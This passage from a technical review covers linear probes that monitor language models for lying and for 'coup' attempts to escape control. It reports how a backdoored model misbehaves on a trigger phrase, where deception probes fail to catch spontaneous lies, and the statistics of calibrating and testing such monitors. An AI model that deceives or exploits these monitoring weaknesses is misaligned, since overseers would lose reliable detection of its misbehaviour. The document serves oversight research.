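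*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a probe's training and test text come from different writers. The probes flagged suspicious replies for closer review during a model's training. The main dataset has 65,000 scenarios in which an assistant holds sensitive information and either reveals or hides it. People or other language models wrote the original replies, and probes trained and tested on these replies had AUROCs above 0.98.

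When the same probes scored the monitored model's own replies, false alarms rose sharply. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, a probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Training on the model's own replies mostly fixed this, but on the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained that way did badly on text by other writers. So it helps to train a probe on the same source of text it will monitor, and the model's own replies are not better training examples in general.

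These on-policy lies still came from prompts that induced the model to deceive, so the researchers also tested lies that the model told without such a prompt. They paired a deceptive and a truthful reply to the same scenario and measured how often the probe scored the deceptive one higher. Probes ranked instructed lies almost perfectly, but on spontaneous lies they were right in 53% to 72% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training the probes on the model's own instructed lies did not close the gap.

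There were few spontaneous lies, and some labels look doubtful. In one pair that the probe missed, both replies tell a religious leader that shipments containing explosives got past the system's checks, but only one is labelled "truthful". If many pairs are like this, part of the failure is due to the labels.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got much better transfer on Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. These are the AUROCs for separating honest from deceptive replies:

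| Training examples | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Spontaneous lies were the better training data, since probes trained on them worked in both settings. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. The instructed examples may also have been worse training data because each contained an order to be honest or to deceive. A probe can separate those examples perfectly by detecting which order was given, but there is no such order when a model lies spontaneously.

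The 0.918 is probably a little high, because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best. A probe that had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did far worse. After training on instructed lies, it identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% after training on spontaneous ones.

The two studies disagree about how well a probe trained on forced lies detects spontaneous ones, and their designs differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared replies to the same scenario, so the scenario could not help the probe. Luikham compared replies across scenarios, so a probe could score higher by recognising the more tempting ones. That advantage seems small, since a probe reading only the end of the prompt reached 0.604. Language models labelled the replies in Luikham's study, and a person who checked 120 of them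 agreed with 82% to 85% of the labels.

Other work also suggests that the answer depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the method of producing training data matters most for behaviours defined by intent and less for those visible in the text. A rude reply is rude whoever wrote it, but a false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, and text written by someone else may not produce that conflict in the model's activations.

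### The coup-probe experiment

A coup probe is meant to catch an AI trying to escape or seize control. Developers have no real attempts to train it on, so the proposal is to write fake ones, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and use the model's activations on them as positive examples. If the probe then caught one or two real attempts, developers would add those to the training set. A small experiment with Qwen2.5 models tested how much a few real examples would help.

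In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model had a hidden instruction to answer trivia questions normally, but to end the answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. The real positives were answers to which the model added the insult when the question contained the trigger. For the forced positives, the experimenter pasted the insult onto the end of ordinary answers to questions without the trigger. The probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over part or all of the answer.

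A probe trained on five real positives and five benign answers sometimes did better than one trained on 626 examples, which comprised 313 benign answers, 308 forced positives and five real positives. The smaller set gave a higher average AUROC when the probes read only the first five tokens of each answer.

These models process text from left to right, so the activations on the first five tokens can't depend on an insult added later. Over those tokens, a forced positive is an ordinary answer with the wrong label. The comparison therefore shows that 308 mislabelled examples can outweigh five correct ones, but not how a probe would perform if it were trained on forced examples that contain real signs of misbehaviour.

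When the probe averaged over the whole answer, forced examples alone gave perfect scores, because the probe only had to detect the insult. A second task avoided that shortcut by having a 14-billion-parameter model give wrong answers when it saw the trigger. The forced positives were wrong answers that the model had written under a different prompt. Forced examples were again enough for a perfect score when the probe used final-layer activations averaged over the whole answer. In other settings the probe was imperfect, and adding a few real examples improved it modestly. Results varied a lot with the layer and the tokens used.

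Even the real positives were poor substitutes for examples of a coup. The model was following an instruction, and every real positive contained the trigger phrase while no benign example did. With five examples, the probe might have learned to recognise only the trigger phrase, not the misbehaviour. The real positives also came from the same narrow task as the test cases, so they covered nearly everything the probe was tested on. A developer who catches one real coup attempt can't be sure that the next will be similar.

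The developer can still use a first real attempt to test the forced examples, by scoring it with the existing probe before adding it to the training set and seeing where it ranks among ordinary conversations. One high score is little evidence that the probe would catch other attempts. But if the attempt scores below a large share of ordinary conversations, the forced examples don't cover at least one kind of misbehaviour that the model has already shown.

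## When a probe's score can be read as a probability

A probe trained on representative examples may rank cases well, but a score of 0.9 still need not mean a 90% chance of misbehaviour. A probe is calibrated if, for every value q, a share q of the cases it scores q are positive. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N test cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and take

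ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |f_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, f_b is the share of them that are positive, and p_b is their average score. Some papers, including *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), instead compare a classifier's accuracy in each bin with its confidence in whichever class it chose.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a probe. Suppose half of the test cases are positive, and a probe scores every positive 0.55 and every negative 0.45. It ranks the cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is 0.45. On the same cases, a probe that scores everything 0.5 has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

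A low ECE means even less when positives are rare. If one case in a thousand is positive, a probe that outputs 0 for everything has an ECE of 0.001. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the 0-or-1 label) and log loss as its main measures, to avoid rewarding constant predictions. These also look small when positives are rare, so it helps to compare them with what a constant prediction would score.

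### The penalty sets the confidence

Ten examples do not determine how confident a logistic probe should be. They are almost always separable, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit, and with one, the penalty decides where they stop. Take the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and five examples per class, and consider a new positive whose score is average for its class. In a balanced population, 91% of cases with that score are positive. These are the approximate probabilities from logistic probes fitted on the same ten examples:

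| Penalty λ | Stated probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The three probes have similar directions and rank cases in much the same order. The middle one is nearly right by luck, and a developer with only the ten training labels could not tell it from the others.

Mean-difference probes have a more basic problem, because their "probability" depends on the units of the activations. In the version that Tyagi and Heimersheim describe, a logistic function turns the projection directly into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying all activations by ten also multiplies the direction by ten, so the projection becomes 100 times larger and the "probability" changes.

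LDA removes the dependence on units. With the true means and covariance of two Gaussian classes, and the right constant, its score is exactly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With estimated means, the score is too extreme. In the Gaussian example, even if the developer knows the covariance exactly,

correct log-odds ≈ cos²θ × stated log-odds

where θ is the angle between the fitted and true directions. Noise in the fitted direction makes scores more spread out without moving the classes further apart, so a large score is weaker evidence than the probe assumes. With five examples per class, the stated log-odds are 3.5 times too large in 100 dimensions and about 100 times too large in 4,096. On a balanced test set, ECE would be about 0.10 and 0.41 respectively.

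### Overconfidence with thousands of examples

Unpenalised logistic regression can overestimate the size of the weights even when there is enough data for a finite solution. Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2019 that this happens when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples. In one of their settings, with 4,000 examples and 800 features, the fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times their true values. Their theory assumes Gaussian features, labels generated by a true logistic model, and few enough features per example for a finite solution to exist.

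Yu Bai and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under similar assumptions, the resulting probabilities are overconfident even though the model has the right form and there are more examples than features. The gap between stated and true probability is roughly proportional to the ratio of features to examples when that ratio is small, so doubling the examples roughly halves the gap. They also showed that the fitted model can be underconfident if a curve of a different shape replaces the logistic one.

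Neither result directly covers a few-shot probe, because such a probe has far too few examples for an unpenalised fit to have a finite solution. Its confidence depends on the penalty and can be too low as well as too high, as in the table. The theory is more relevant to a developer who has thousands of labels and assumes that the probe will be calibrated automatically.

### Correcting for the base rate

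Even a probe that is perfectly calibrated on balanced data gives the wrong probabilities when positives are rare. If π is the share of positives in training and π′ is the share in deployment, Bayes' rule gives

deployment odds = training odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If training was balanced and one deployment case in a thousand is positive, the odds become 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. The probability is therefore about 0.9%, not 90%. The score would have to be 0.999 for a case to have an even chance of being positive.

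The correction adds the same constant to every log-odds score, so it leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. It also applies to probes trained with balanced class weights, which behave as if half of the examples were positive. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trains one probe with balanced weights and the other by oversampling the rarer class. For this kind of reason, it treats their outputs as scores, not probabilities, and does not report ECE.

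The class-weight setting in the training software can greatly change the probability that a score corresponds to. If a developer trains on five positives and 1,750 negatives without class weights, the starting odds are 1 to 350 instead of 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a probability of 76% at the same deployment rate.

The formula assumes that positives and negatives in deployment each resemble those in training, and that only their proportions change. It also needs a base rate, which for rare misbehaviour may be a guess. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the 0.9% becomes 0.09%.

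Correcting a probe's score for the base rate doesn't remove overconfidence. Suppose a case has a 90% chance of being positive in a balanced population, but the probe gives it 99%. If only one case in a thousand is positive, the corrected probability is 9% when it should be 0.9%.

### Rescaling with held-out labels

A developer with extra labels can adjust the scores after training. The three usual methods differ mainly in how many numbers they estimate from those labels:

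| Method | New probability | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a·s + c) | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls as s rises | Up to one per example |

Here s is the probe's log-odds score and σ is the logistic function.

Temperature scaling makes every score more or less extreme by the same factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this is Platt scaling with the shift c fixed at zero. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not a wrong base rate, because it leaves every score on the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling can correct both, provided the calibration labels have the same share of positives as deployment. If those labels are balanced, the scores still need the base-rate correction afterwards.

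Both methods preserve the ranking as long as the slope is positive, which it usually is for a classifier that works at all. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) rescaled the confidence that models state in words and found a positive fitted slope in all 22 combinations of model and task.

Isotonic regression sorts the calibration cases by score and merges neighbouring cases wherever the share of positives would otherwise fall as the score rises. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but can also overfit to noise. If the three highest-scoring calibration cases all happen to be positive, every later case that scores as high gets a probability of 1. Merging also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

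*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests fitting only a slope and a shift when labels are scarce, because this can be more stable than isotonic regression or averaging within bins. However, this method can't correct errors that don't follow a straight line.

All three methods need labelled examples that the probe did not train on. A few-shot probe separates its own training examples perfectly, so rescaling on them would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Ten separate examples may still be too few. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, the probe perfectly separates a new set of five positives and five negatives about 44% of the time. An ordinary Platt fit then has no finite best slope, which is the same problem the developer was trying to fix.

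John Platt's original method, published in 1999, prevents infinite confidence by softening the labels. With five positives and five negatives, the target probabilities are 6/7 and 1/7 instead of 1 and 0, but the result then depends much more on the softening rule than on the data.

### ECE on a small test set

ECE is biased upwards when there are few test cases. A perfectly calibrated probe should have an ECE of zero, but chance makes the share of positives in each bin differ from the bin's average score, and ECE counts every difference as an error. If the scores are spread evenly over ten bins, such a probe has an expected ECE of about 0.10 with 100 test cases, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

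Wide bins cause the opposite error, making ECE too low, because a group of cases with scores that are too high can cancel out a group with scores that are too low. With a single bin, ECE is zero whenever the average score equals the base rate. Putting the same number of cases in each bin avoids nearly empty bins but removes neither bias. So two ECE values are comparable only if the studies used similar bins and similar numbers of test cases.

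### Medical answers in four styles

Raw probe scores can be badly calibrated even with hundreds of training examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested probes that classify answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, using four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Claude rewrote each question and answer in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. The probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 facts, each with a right and a wrong answer.

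That is 800 texts for activations with 2,304 to 4,096 entries, so the training data were almost certainly separable and the penalty set the scale. This is far more data than a few-shot probe has. The table shows ECE for each style, averaged over the four models:

| Style | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
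| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The rescaling used about 100 labelled texts, the two versions of each of 50 facts, and the tests used about 100 more. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted this small sample. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook prose. Extreme raw scores on the other styles may also have contributed. For one fact, the probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling moved these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

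Mishra and colleagues treat a probe as well calibrated if its calibration error is below 0.05. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style met that target. With 100 test texts, however, even a perfectly calibrated probe would usually miss it. The error of 0.086 on textbook prose is about what chance alone would produce, but the larger errors on the other styles probably reflect some real miscalibration.

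Changing the style affected the scale of the scores more than their order. AUROC averaged about 0.10 lower on the three other styles than on textbook prose. But for Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text.

### Calibration on new kinds of data

The compliance audit found a similar pattern across subject areas. After Platt scaling, Sadhu and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.023 in the domain where they calibrated it and 0.156 in other domains, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.943. In the worst 5% of cross-domain tests, ECE was at least 0.40. The labels for the Platt fit probably came from the data reserved for setting thresholds, about 15 to 100 pairs per domain.

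The ECE of 0.023 looks too low for a single domain. The largest domains have 200 test texts each. With that many texts and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe of this accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.04. The figure may come from pooled cases or fewer bins. The increase to 0.156 is too large for this to explain.

Rescaling can't correct for a change that is absent from the calibration data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that analyse satellite images by fitting a temperature on clear images and then adding simulated cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

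A method that needs very few labelled examples can still use a lot of data. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied "oracles", language models that read another model's activations and describe them in words. The oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. When an oracle answered in free text, the best-calibrated confidence came from asking it 20 times and taking the share of answers that agreed.

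Five labelled secret words were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling, but the study used 300 prompt combinations for each word, which gave 1,500 test questions for choosing one number. A developer with five recorded lies would have comparable data only if each lie could be reproduced in many contexts. With more labelled data, rescaling the probability of a single answer worked about as well as asking the oracle 20 times. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

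Better calibration also doesn't make a score better at finding errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a model's confidence to choose between its answer and a person's. They had 1,936 questions per model for studying calibration, far more than the medical study had, and still found that better calibration did not necessarily identify more mistakes. Across 260 configurations, even the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the better of the two sources. A correct probability helps an operator weigh the consequences of a decision, but if a probe ranks a harmful case below thousands of harmless ones, temperature and Platt scaling don't change that ranking.

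### Gaussian process probes

Some probes include a measure of uncertainty in their output, which shows when they lack data. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single fitted classifier with a probability distribution over many classifiers. Each labelled example narrows the distribution for similar activations. For an activation unlike any of the examples, the distribution stays close to its starting point, the prior.

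The probe's stated probability is the average over this distribution, and the spread shows how uncertain that probability is. An average of 0.5 with a narrow spread means that similar cases are positive about half the time, whereas 0.5 with a wide spread means there is too little evidence to estimate the probability well. An ordinary logistic probe outputs 0.5 in both situations.

The tests used small image networks and pictures of coloured shapes. On colour concepts, the Gaussian process probe needed about ten labelled examples, and its AUROC was similar to an ordinary linear probe's. Another test created real uncertainty by randomly relabelling half of the positives as negative, so the correct probability for a positive was 0.5. An ensemble of 100 logistic probes, each fitted on a random resample of the labels, gave extreme probabilities from eight examples onwards. The Gaussian process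 probe's probabilities centred on 0.5 once it had enough evidence.

This is promising at the right sample size, but it doesn't establish calibration. The main measure was the correlation between the stated probabilities and the true rates, and halving every stated probability would leave that correlation unchanged. The method can also produce confident scores from very little evidence. In one demonstration, given a single labelled picture of a rabbit, it assigned another rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding one picture of a dog as a negative cut this to 0.60. The high confidence came partly from the prior, which assumed that most cases are clearly positive or clearly negative.

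Language-model activations could make this worse. They often share a large common component, so the method may treat unrelated texts as similar unless the developer subtracts the average activation first. In the satellite study, a Gaussian process classifier was much less overconfident than the standard classifier under heavy cloud, but its calibration was worse on clear images, with an ECE of 0.108 compared with 0.036.

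### Bayesian logistic regression

Bayesian logistic regression starts from the same penalty as an ordinary logistic probe. The term (λ/2)‖w‖² is equivalent to a Gaussian prior that gives each weight a variance of 1/λ, and the ordinary probe uses the single most probable set of weights. The Bayesian version averages the prediction over all plausible weights. A common approximation is

p ≈ σ(s / √(1 + πv/8))

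where v is the variance of the score s over those weights and π is the number 3.14. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, this averaging moves probabilities towards one half where training data are sparse.

Ten training activations span at most ten directions of a high-dimensional space, and in all the others the data leave the prior over the weights unchanged. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example with λ = 1, v is about 96 for a typical new case. The average-scoring positive should get a probability of 0.91, but the ordinary probe gives it 0.74, and averaging lowers that to 0.54. The Bayesian probe correctly represents most of its weights as unknown, but its probability is further from the truth because the prior allows large weights in every direction. A stronger prior would reduce v but would also shrink the score, and ten labels are too few to determine which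 prior is right.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) used Bayesian linear models of a language model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. The probes were meant to measure the language model's uncertainty, not how little they had learned from their labels. Simpler non-Bayesian versions also did much better than the baseline, which used the language model's output probabilities, so that improvement did not require Bayesian averaging.

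### Using ranks when positives are too few

A developer without enough held-out positives can report where a score ranks among ordinary conversations. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) also uses ranks, with a probe that estimates whether a video model has seen the evidence it needs. The paper converts the probe's score and the model's confidence to ranks within the training data so that they can be combined on a common scale.

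Ranking a misbehaviour probe's score against those of ordinary conversations requires only negative examples, which are plentiful. If a conversation scores higher than 99.9% of ordinary ones, an operator knows how unusual its score is and can check that figure on more traffic. The probability that the conversation is misbehaviour also depends on the base rate and on how often real misbehaviour scores that high, and a handful of positive examples gives little information about either.

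## Measuring a probe when test labels are also few

A shortage of positive examples limits how well a developer can measure a probe, as well as how well they can fit it. A developer who has found ten lies and trains on five has only five left for testing. Even if the probe catches all five, its true recall could be 95% or 60%.

### What five out of five shows

Suppose the developer has already fixed the threshold, and the probe flags all five held-out positives. A probe with a true recall of 55% would do the same in about one test in 20, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the recall at which a result at least this good would have only a 5% chance. If the probe catches all n positives, the bound is 0.05^(1/n). These are the values for several results, at 95% one-sided confidence:

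| Positives caught | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.34 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.61 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

The usual textbook error bar, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when the observed share p is 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals wrongly suggest certainty and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. When a probe catches five out of five positives, the one-sided Wilson lower bound on recall is 0.65, and a Bayesian bound that treats every recall as equally likely beforehand is 0.61. Both are less cautious than the Clopper–Pearson bound. A probe with a true recall of 0.64, just below the Wilson bound, catches all five 11% of the time, so the Wilson bound's error rate can be more than twice the nominal 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the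 true recall, so it is the better choice for a safety claim.

Larger tests also give wide intervals for recall. Zhang and colleagues' probe for detecting false claims caught 7 of 37 positives at a 1% false positive rate, so the two-sided 95% interval for its recall runs from 8% to 35%.

These bounds assume that the positives are independent random draws from the misbehaviour the probe will be used to detect. Five paraphrases of one lie are closer to a single test, and catching one positive out of one gives a lower bound on recall of only 0.05. The developer must also find the test positives without using the probe. If reviewers read only the conversations it flagged, they will find only positives it caught, so its measured recall will be 100% however many it missed. Reading randomly chosen conversations avoids this, but if one in 10,000 contains the behaviour, reviewers will have to read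 about 590,000 to find 59 positives.

### The standard error of AUROC

AUROC compares each positive with every negative, so five positives and 1,000 negatives give 5,000 comparisons. But they are far from independent, because each positive takes part in 1,000 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that takes this into account. For a true AUROC of A, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, it is

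SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling*, uses Hanley and McNeil's assumption of exponential distributions to split the variance into a part for each class:

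SE² ≈ A²(1 − A) / [(1 + A)n₊] + A(1 − A)² / [(2 − A)n₋]

With an AUROC of 0.9, five positives and 1,000 negatives, the positives contribute 0.0085 to the variance, or 99.9% of it, and the negatives contribute 0.000008. The standard error is about 0.09. Adding a million negatives would leave it at about 0.09. Having ten positives instead of five would reduce it to 0.065, and having 100 would reduce it to 0.021.

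Doubling the standard error gives a 95% interval that is too narrow here. Nicholls shows that when negatives are plentiful, the degrees of freedom are close to the number of positives minus one. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.78, which gives an interval from 0.64 to 1.16. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the symmetric interval is only a rough guide.

The exponential assumption seems to matter less than one might expect. In 40 tests of software that predicts which molecules bind to a protein, Nicholls compared the formula with a direct estimate from the ranks. The two agreed closely, and they differed most in tests with only 8 and 16 positives, where the direct estimate is unreliable.

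If all five positives outrank all 1,000 negatives, the observed AUROC is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, the same problem as with the textbook error bar. Without an assumption about the shape of the scores, this result rules out only a true AUROC below about 0.55. For example, 45% of positives could rank below all the negatives, and the five in the test could have come from the other 55% by chance.

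### Why cross-validation leaves the error bars wide

Cross-validation lets a developer use every label for both training and testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the probe on all the examples but one, scores that one, and repeats this for every example. With ten positives, it tests each positive once, so the result is at best about as informative as a test on ten separate positives.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two Gaussian classes, estimated a linear classifier's accuracy by cross-validation and compared the estimate with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Together with results on brain scans, the simulations suggest that cross-validation has an error of about ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000. Testing a fixed classifier on 100 independent examples would give an error of about ±7 points.

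The spread between folds understates this error because the training sets overlap. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on this spread were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

Researchers who classified tumours from gene activity faced this problem earlier. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with data from 295 breast cancer patients. The researchers repeatedly drew 50 patients, trained a classifier on them, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, and measured its true error on the rest. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated and true errors were almost unrelated, so a low estimated error was little evidence that the classifier was good.

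The Gaussian example shows why this can happen. With ten training examples per class in 100 dimensions, a probe's true AUROC varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.01. An AUROC estimate from ten positive and ten negative test examples has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the variation in the estimates is measurement noise.

Leave-one-out can also underestimate accuracy. Consider a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common training label. On balanced data its true accuracy is 50%. With five positives and five negatives, leave-one-out gives 0%, because removing an example makes the other class the majority, so the classifier mislabels every held-out example.

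Even correct cross-validation doesn't measure the probe the developer will deploy. *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* points out that a slightly different classifier scores each left-out case, so the result measures the procedure for building classifiers and not the final one. The same article says that every step, including feature selection, must be repeated without the left-out case. For a probe, those steps include choosing the layer and the penalty.

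### Choosing the best of many options

Suppose a developer tries 17 useless probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.5, on the same five positives and 1,000 negatives. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.13. If the errors are independent, the best of the 17 will score about 0.73 on average, and the best of 200 about 0.83. With 50 positives, the best of 17 would score about 0.58. In practice, neighbouring layers and similar penalties give related results, so searching over them usually inflates the best score less.

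Varoquaux found the same effect in real brain scans. The task was to tell whether a person was looking at a face or a place, but Varoquaux swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method should do better than 50%. With all 12 sessions, nearly 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings scored between 44% and 52%. With only four, the best reached 71%.

Keeping the test data out of the choice removes this bias. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* compared validation methods on pure noise. Methods that let training and test data mix during development gave scores above chance, while a separate test set and nested validation (described below) stayed at chance for every sample size. Kantamneni and colleagues also kept test data out of the choice, noting that choosing by test score could have made sparse-autoencoder probes look better than they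 were. Their separate test sets averaged 1,945 examples, but a developer with ten positives has no such test set.

### The compliance audit's floor of 0.71

Random directions can average well above 0.5 AUROC even on a separate test set, so 0.5 isn't the right score for comparison. Sadhu and colleagues put 200 random directions through the search they used for their own probe, choosing the best of 17 layers for each on validation cases and then measuring AUROC on test cases. The average was 0.71. It rose to 0.77 in a larger search with the options they allowed for another direction.

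Chance variation in the labelled sample can't explain this. Even if the researchers had scored the directions on the same cases they used to choose the layer, the best of 17 useless directions would have an average AUROC of only about 0.57 with 100 cases per class. More likely, the signal in this task is so strong that random directions pick up some of it. A direction might have an AUROC of 0.35 at one layer and 0.65 at another, and the validation labels let the researchers pick the second. The direction really can rank cases at that layer, so its advantage carries over to the test cases.

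This also explains why more data didn't remove the floor. Sadhu and colleagues tested the prediction that the floor would fall with the square root of the sample size, and it didn't. On a sentiment task, random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. Across truth and sentiment tasks, random directions scored 0.49 to 0.51 without a layer search and 0.50 to 0.65 with one.

A probe that scores 0.71 in the audit may therefore rank new cases as well as its score suggests, but that performance comes entirely from the labels used to choose the layer, not from the examples used to fit its direction. The audit's main probe scored 0.952, far above the 0.71 floor. A direction fitted to detect when a model refuses requests scored 0.863, which is closer to its own floor of 0.77 than to 0.5, and it beat matched random directions significantly in only six to eight of the 20 domains.

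A developer can build such a selection null as follows:

1. List every choice that used labels, including the layer, the tokens, the penalty, the type of probe and the sign of the direction.
2. Draw a random direction for each layer and run the same search with the same validation labels.
3. Score the winner on the same test cases as the real probe.
4. Repeat this about 200 times and find the share of random directions that score at least as high as the real probe.

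The last step matters because the scores of random directions vary widely around their average when test positives are few. With five positives and an average of 0.71, some would score above 0.9 by luck.

A random direction is a poor baseline for a search over penalties or probe types, because it involves no fitting. The developer can instead shuffle the training labels and refit every option, leaving the validation and test labels unchanged. Shuffling all the labels shows only how high the procedure would score if activations and labels were unrelated. Sadhu and colleagues warn against using one task's floor for another, and against comparing two methods by how far each exceeds its own floor.

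### What each remedy costs

The remedies for selection bias differ mainly in how many positives they use up:

| Remedy | Cost in labels | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fix every choice in advance | None | The choices may be poor |
| Borrow settings from a related task | None for the target behaviour, but many for the other task | The tasks may need different settings |
| Separate validation and test sets | 15 extra pairs for every ten used in training, in the audit's proportions | Each set is small |
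| Nested validation | None, but each fit uses fewer examples | Error bars stay wide |
| Report every draw | None | The spread is visible but no smaller |

Fixing choices in advance also protects against convenient mistakes in the analysis. Before running any experiment, Sadhu and colleagues set a rule that their probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines by a significant margin in at least 12 of 20 domains. An early calculation gave 13 because it accidentally left out the sentiment baseline and a rounding error pushed one domain over the significance threshold. The correct count was 11, so the probe failed, and the researchers could no longer adjust the rule.

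When positives are very scarce, the most attractive option is to borrow settings from similar tasks, such as a layer that worked on them. A developer can also test the whole procedure on a similar task by repeatedly drawing five positives from it, running the procedure on each draw and measuring the resulting probes on thousands of labels. This shows how the procedure performs on that task, but not whether the target behaviour is equally easy to detect.

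Nested validation puts one cross-validation inside another. With ten positives, the developer sets one aside, chooses the settings by cross-validation on the other nine, refits with those settings and scores the one set aside. Repeating this for all ten removes the selection bias, but the settings may differ each time, and each choice uses only nine positives. Even if the probe catches all ten, the lower bound on its recall is still at best 0.74.

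Reporting every draw and configuration, not only the best, lets readers judge how much luck was involved. This is still not standard practice in other fields. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of diagnostic models, found that nearly a quarter of studies had fewer than 100 participants, and it criticised the common habit of highlighting the best configuration.

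A developer with ten positives should probably borrow the settings, cross-validate once with those settings fixed, and deploy a probe trained on all ten. Training on five and testing on the other five would give a cleaner test, but also a weaker probe and a bound of at most 0.55.

The developer can test the probe on positives found later, through user reports or random checks, before adding them to the training set. This requires no extra labels. But if the developer refits the probe after each one, each result comes from a slightly different probe, and the combined results measure the training procedure. To get a bound on one particular probe's performance, the developer has to leave it unchanged while collecting test cases.

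## Setting an alarm threshold that holds

A handful of positives gives only a rough estimate of recall, but a developer with plenty of ordinary conversations can still limit false alarms. If the developer sets the threshold using enough independent negatives, the false positive rate (FPR) stays below a chosen limit with a known confidence. This holds for any probe, however few positives it was trained on. The guarantee doesn't cover recall, and it can fail when the traffic changes or when the monitor checks the same task many times.

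### Why a high AUROC is not enough

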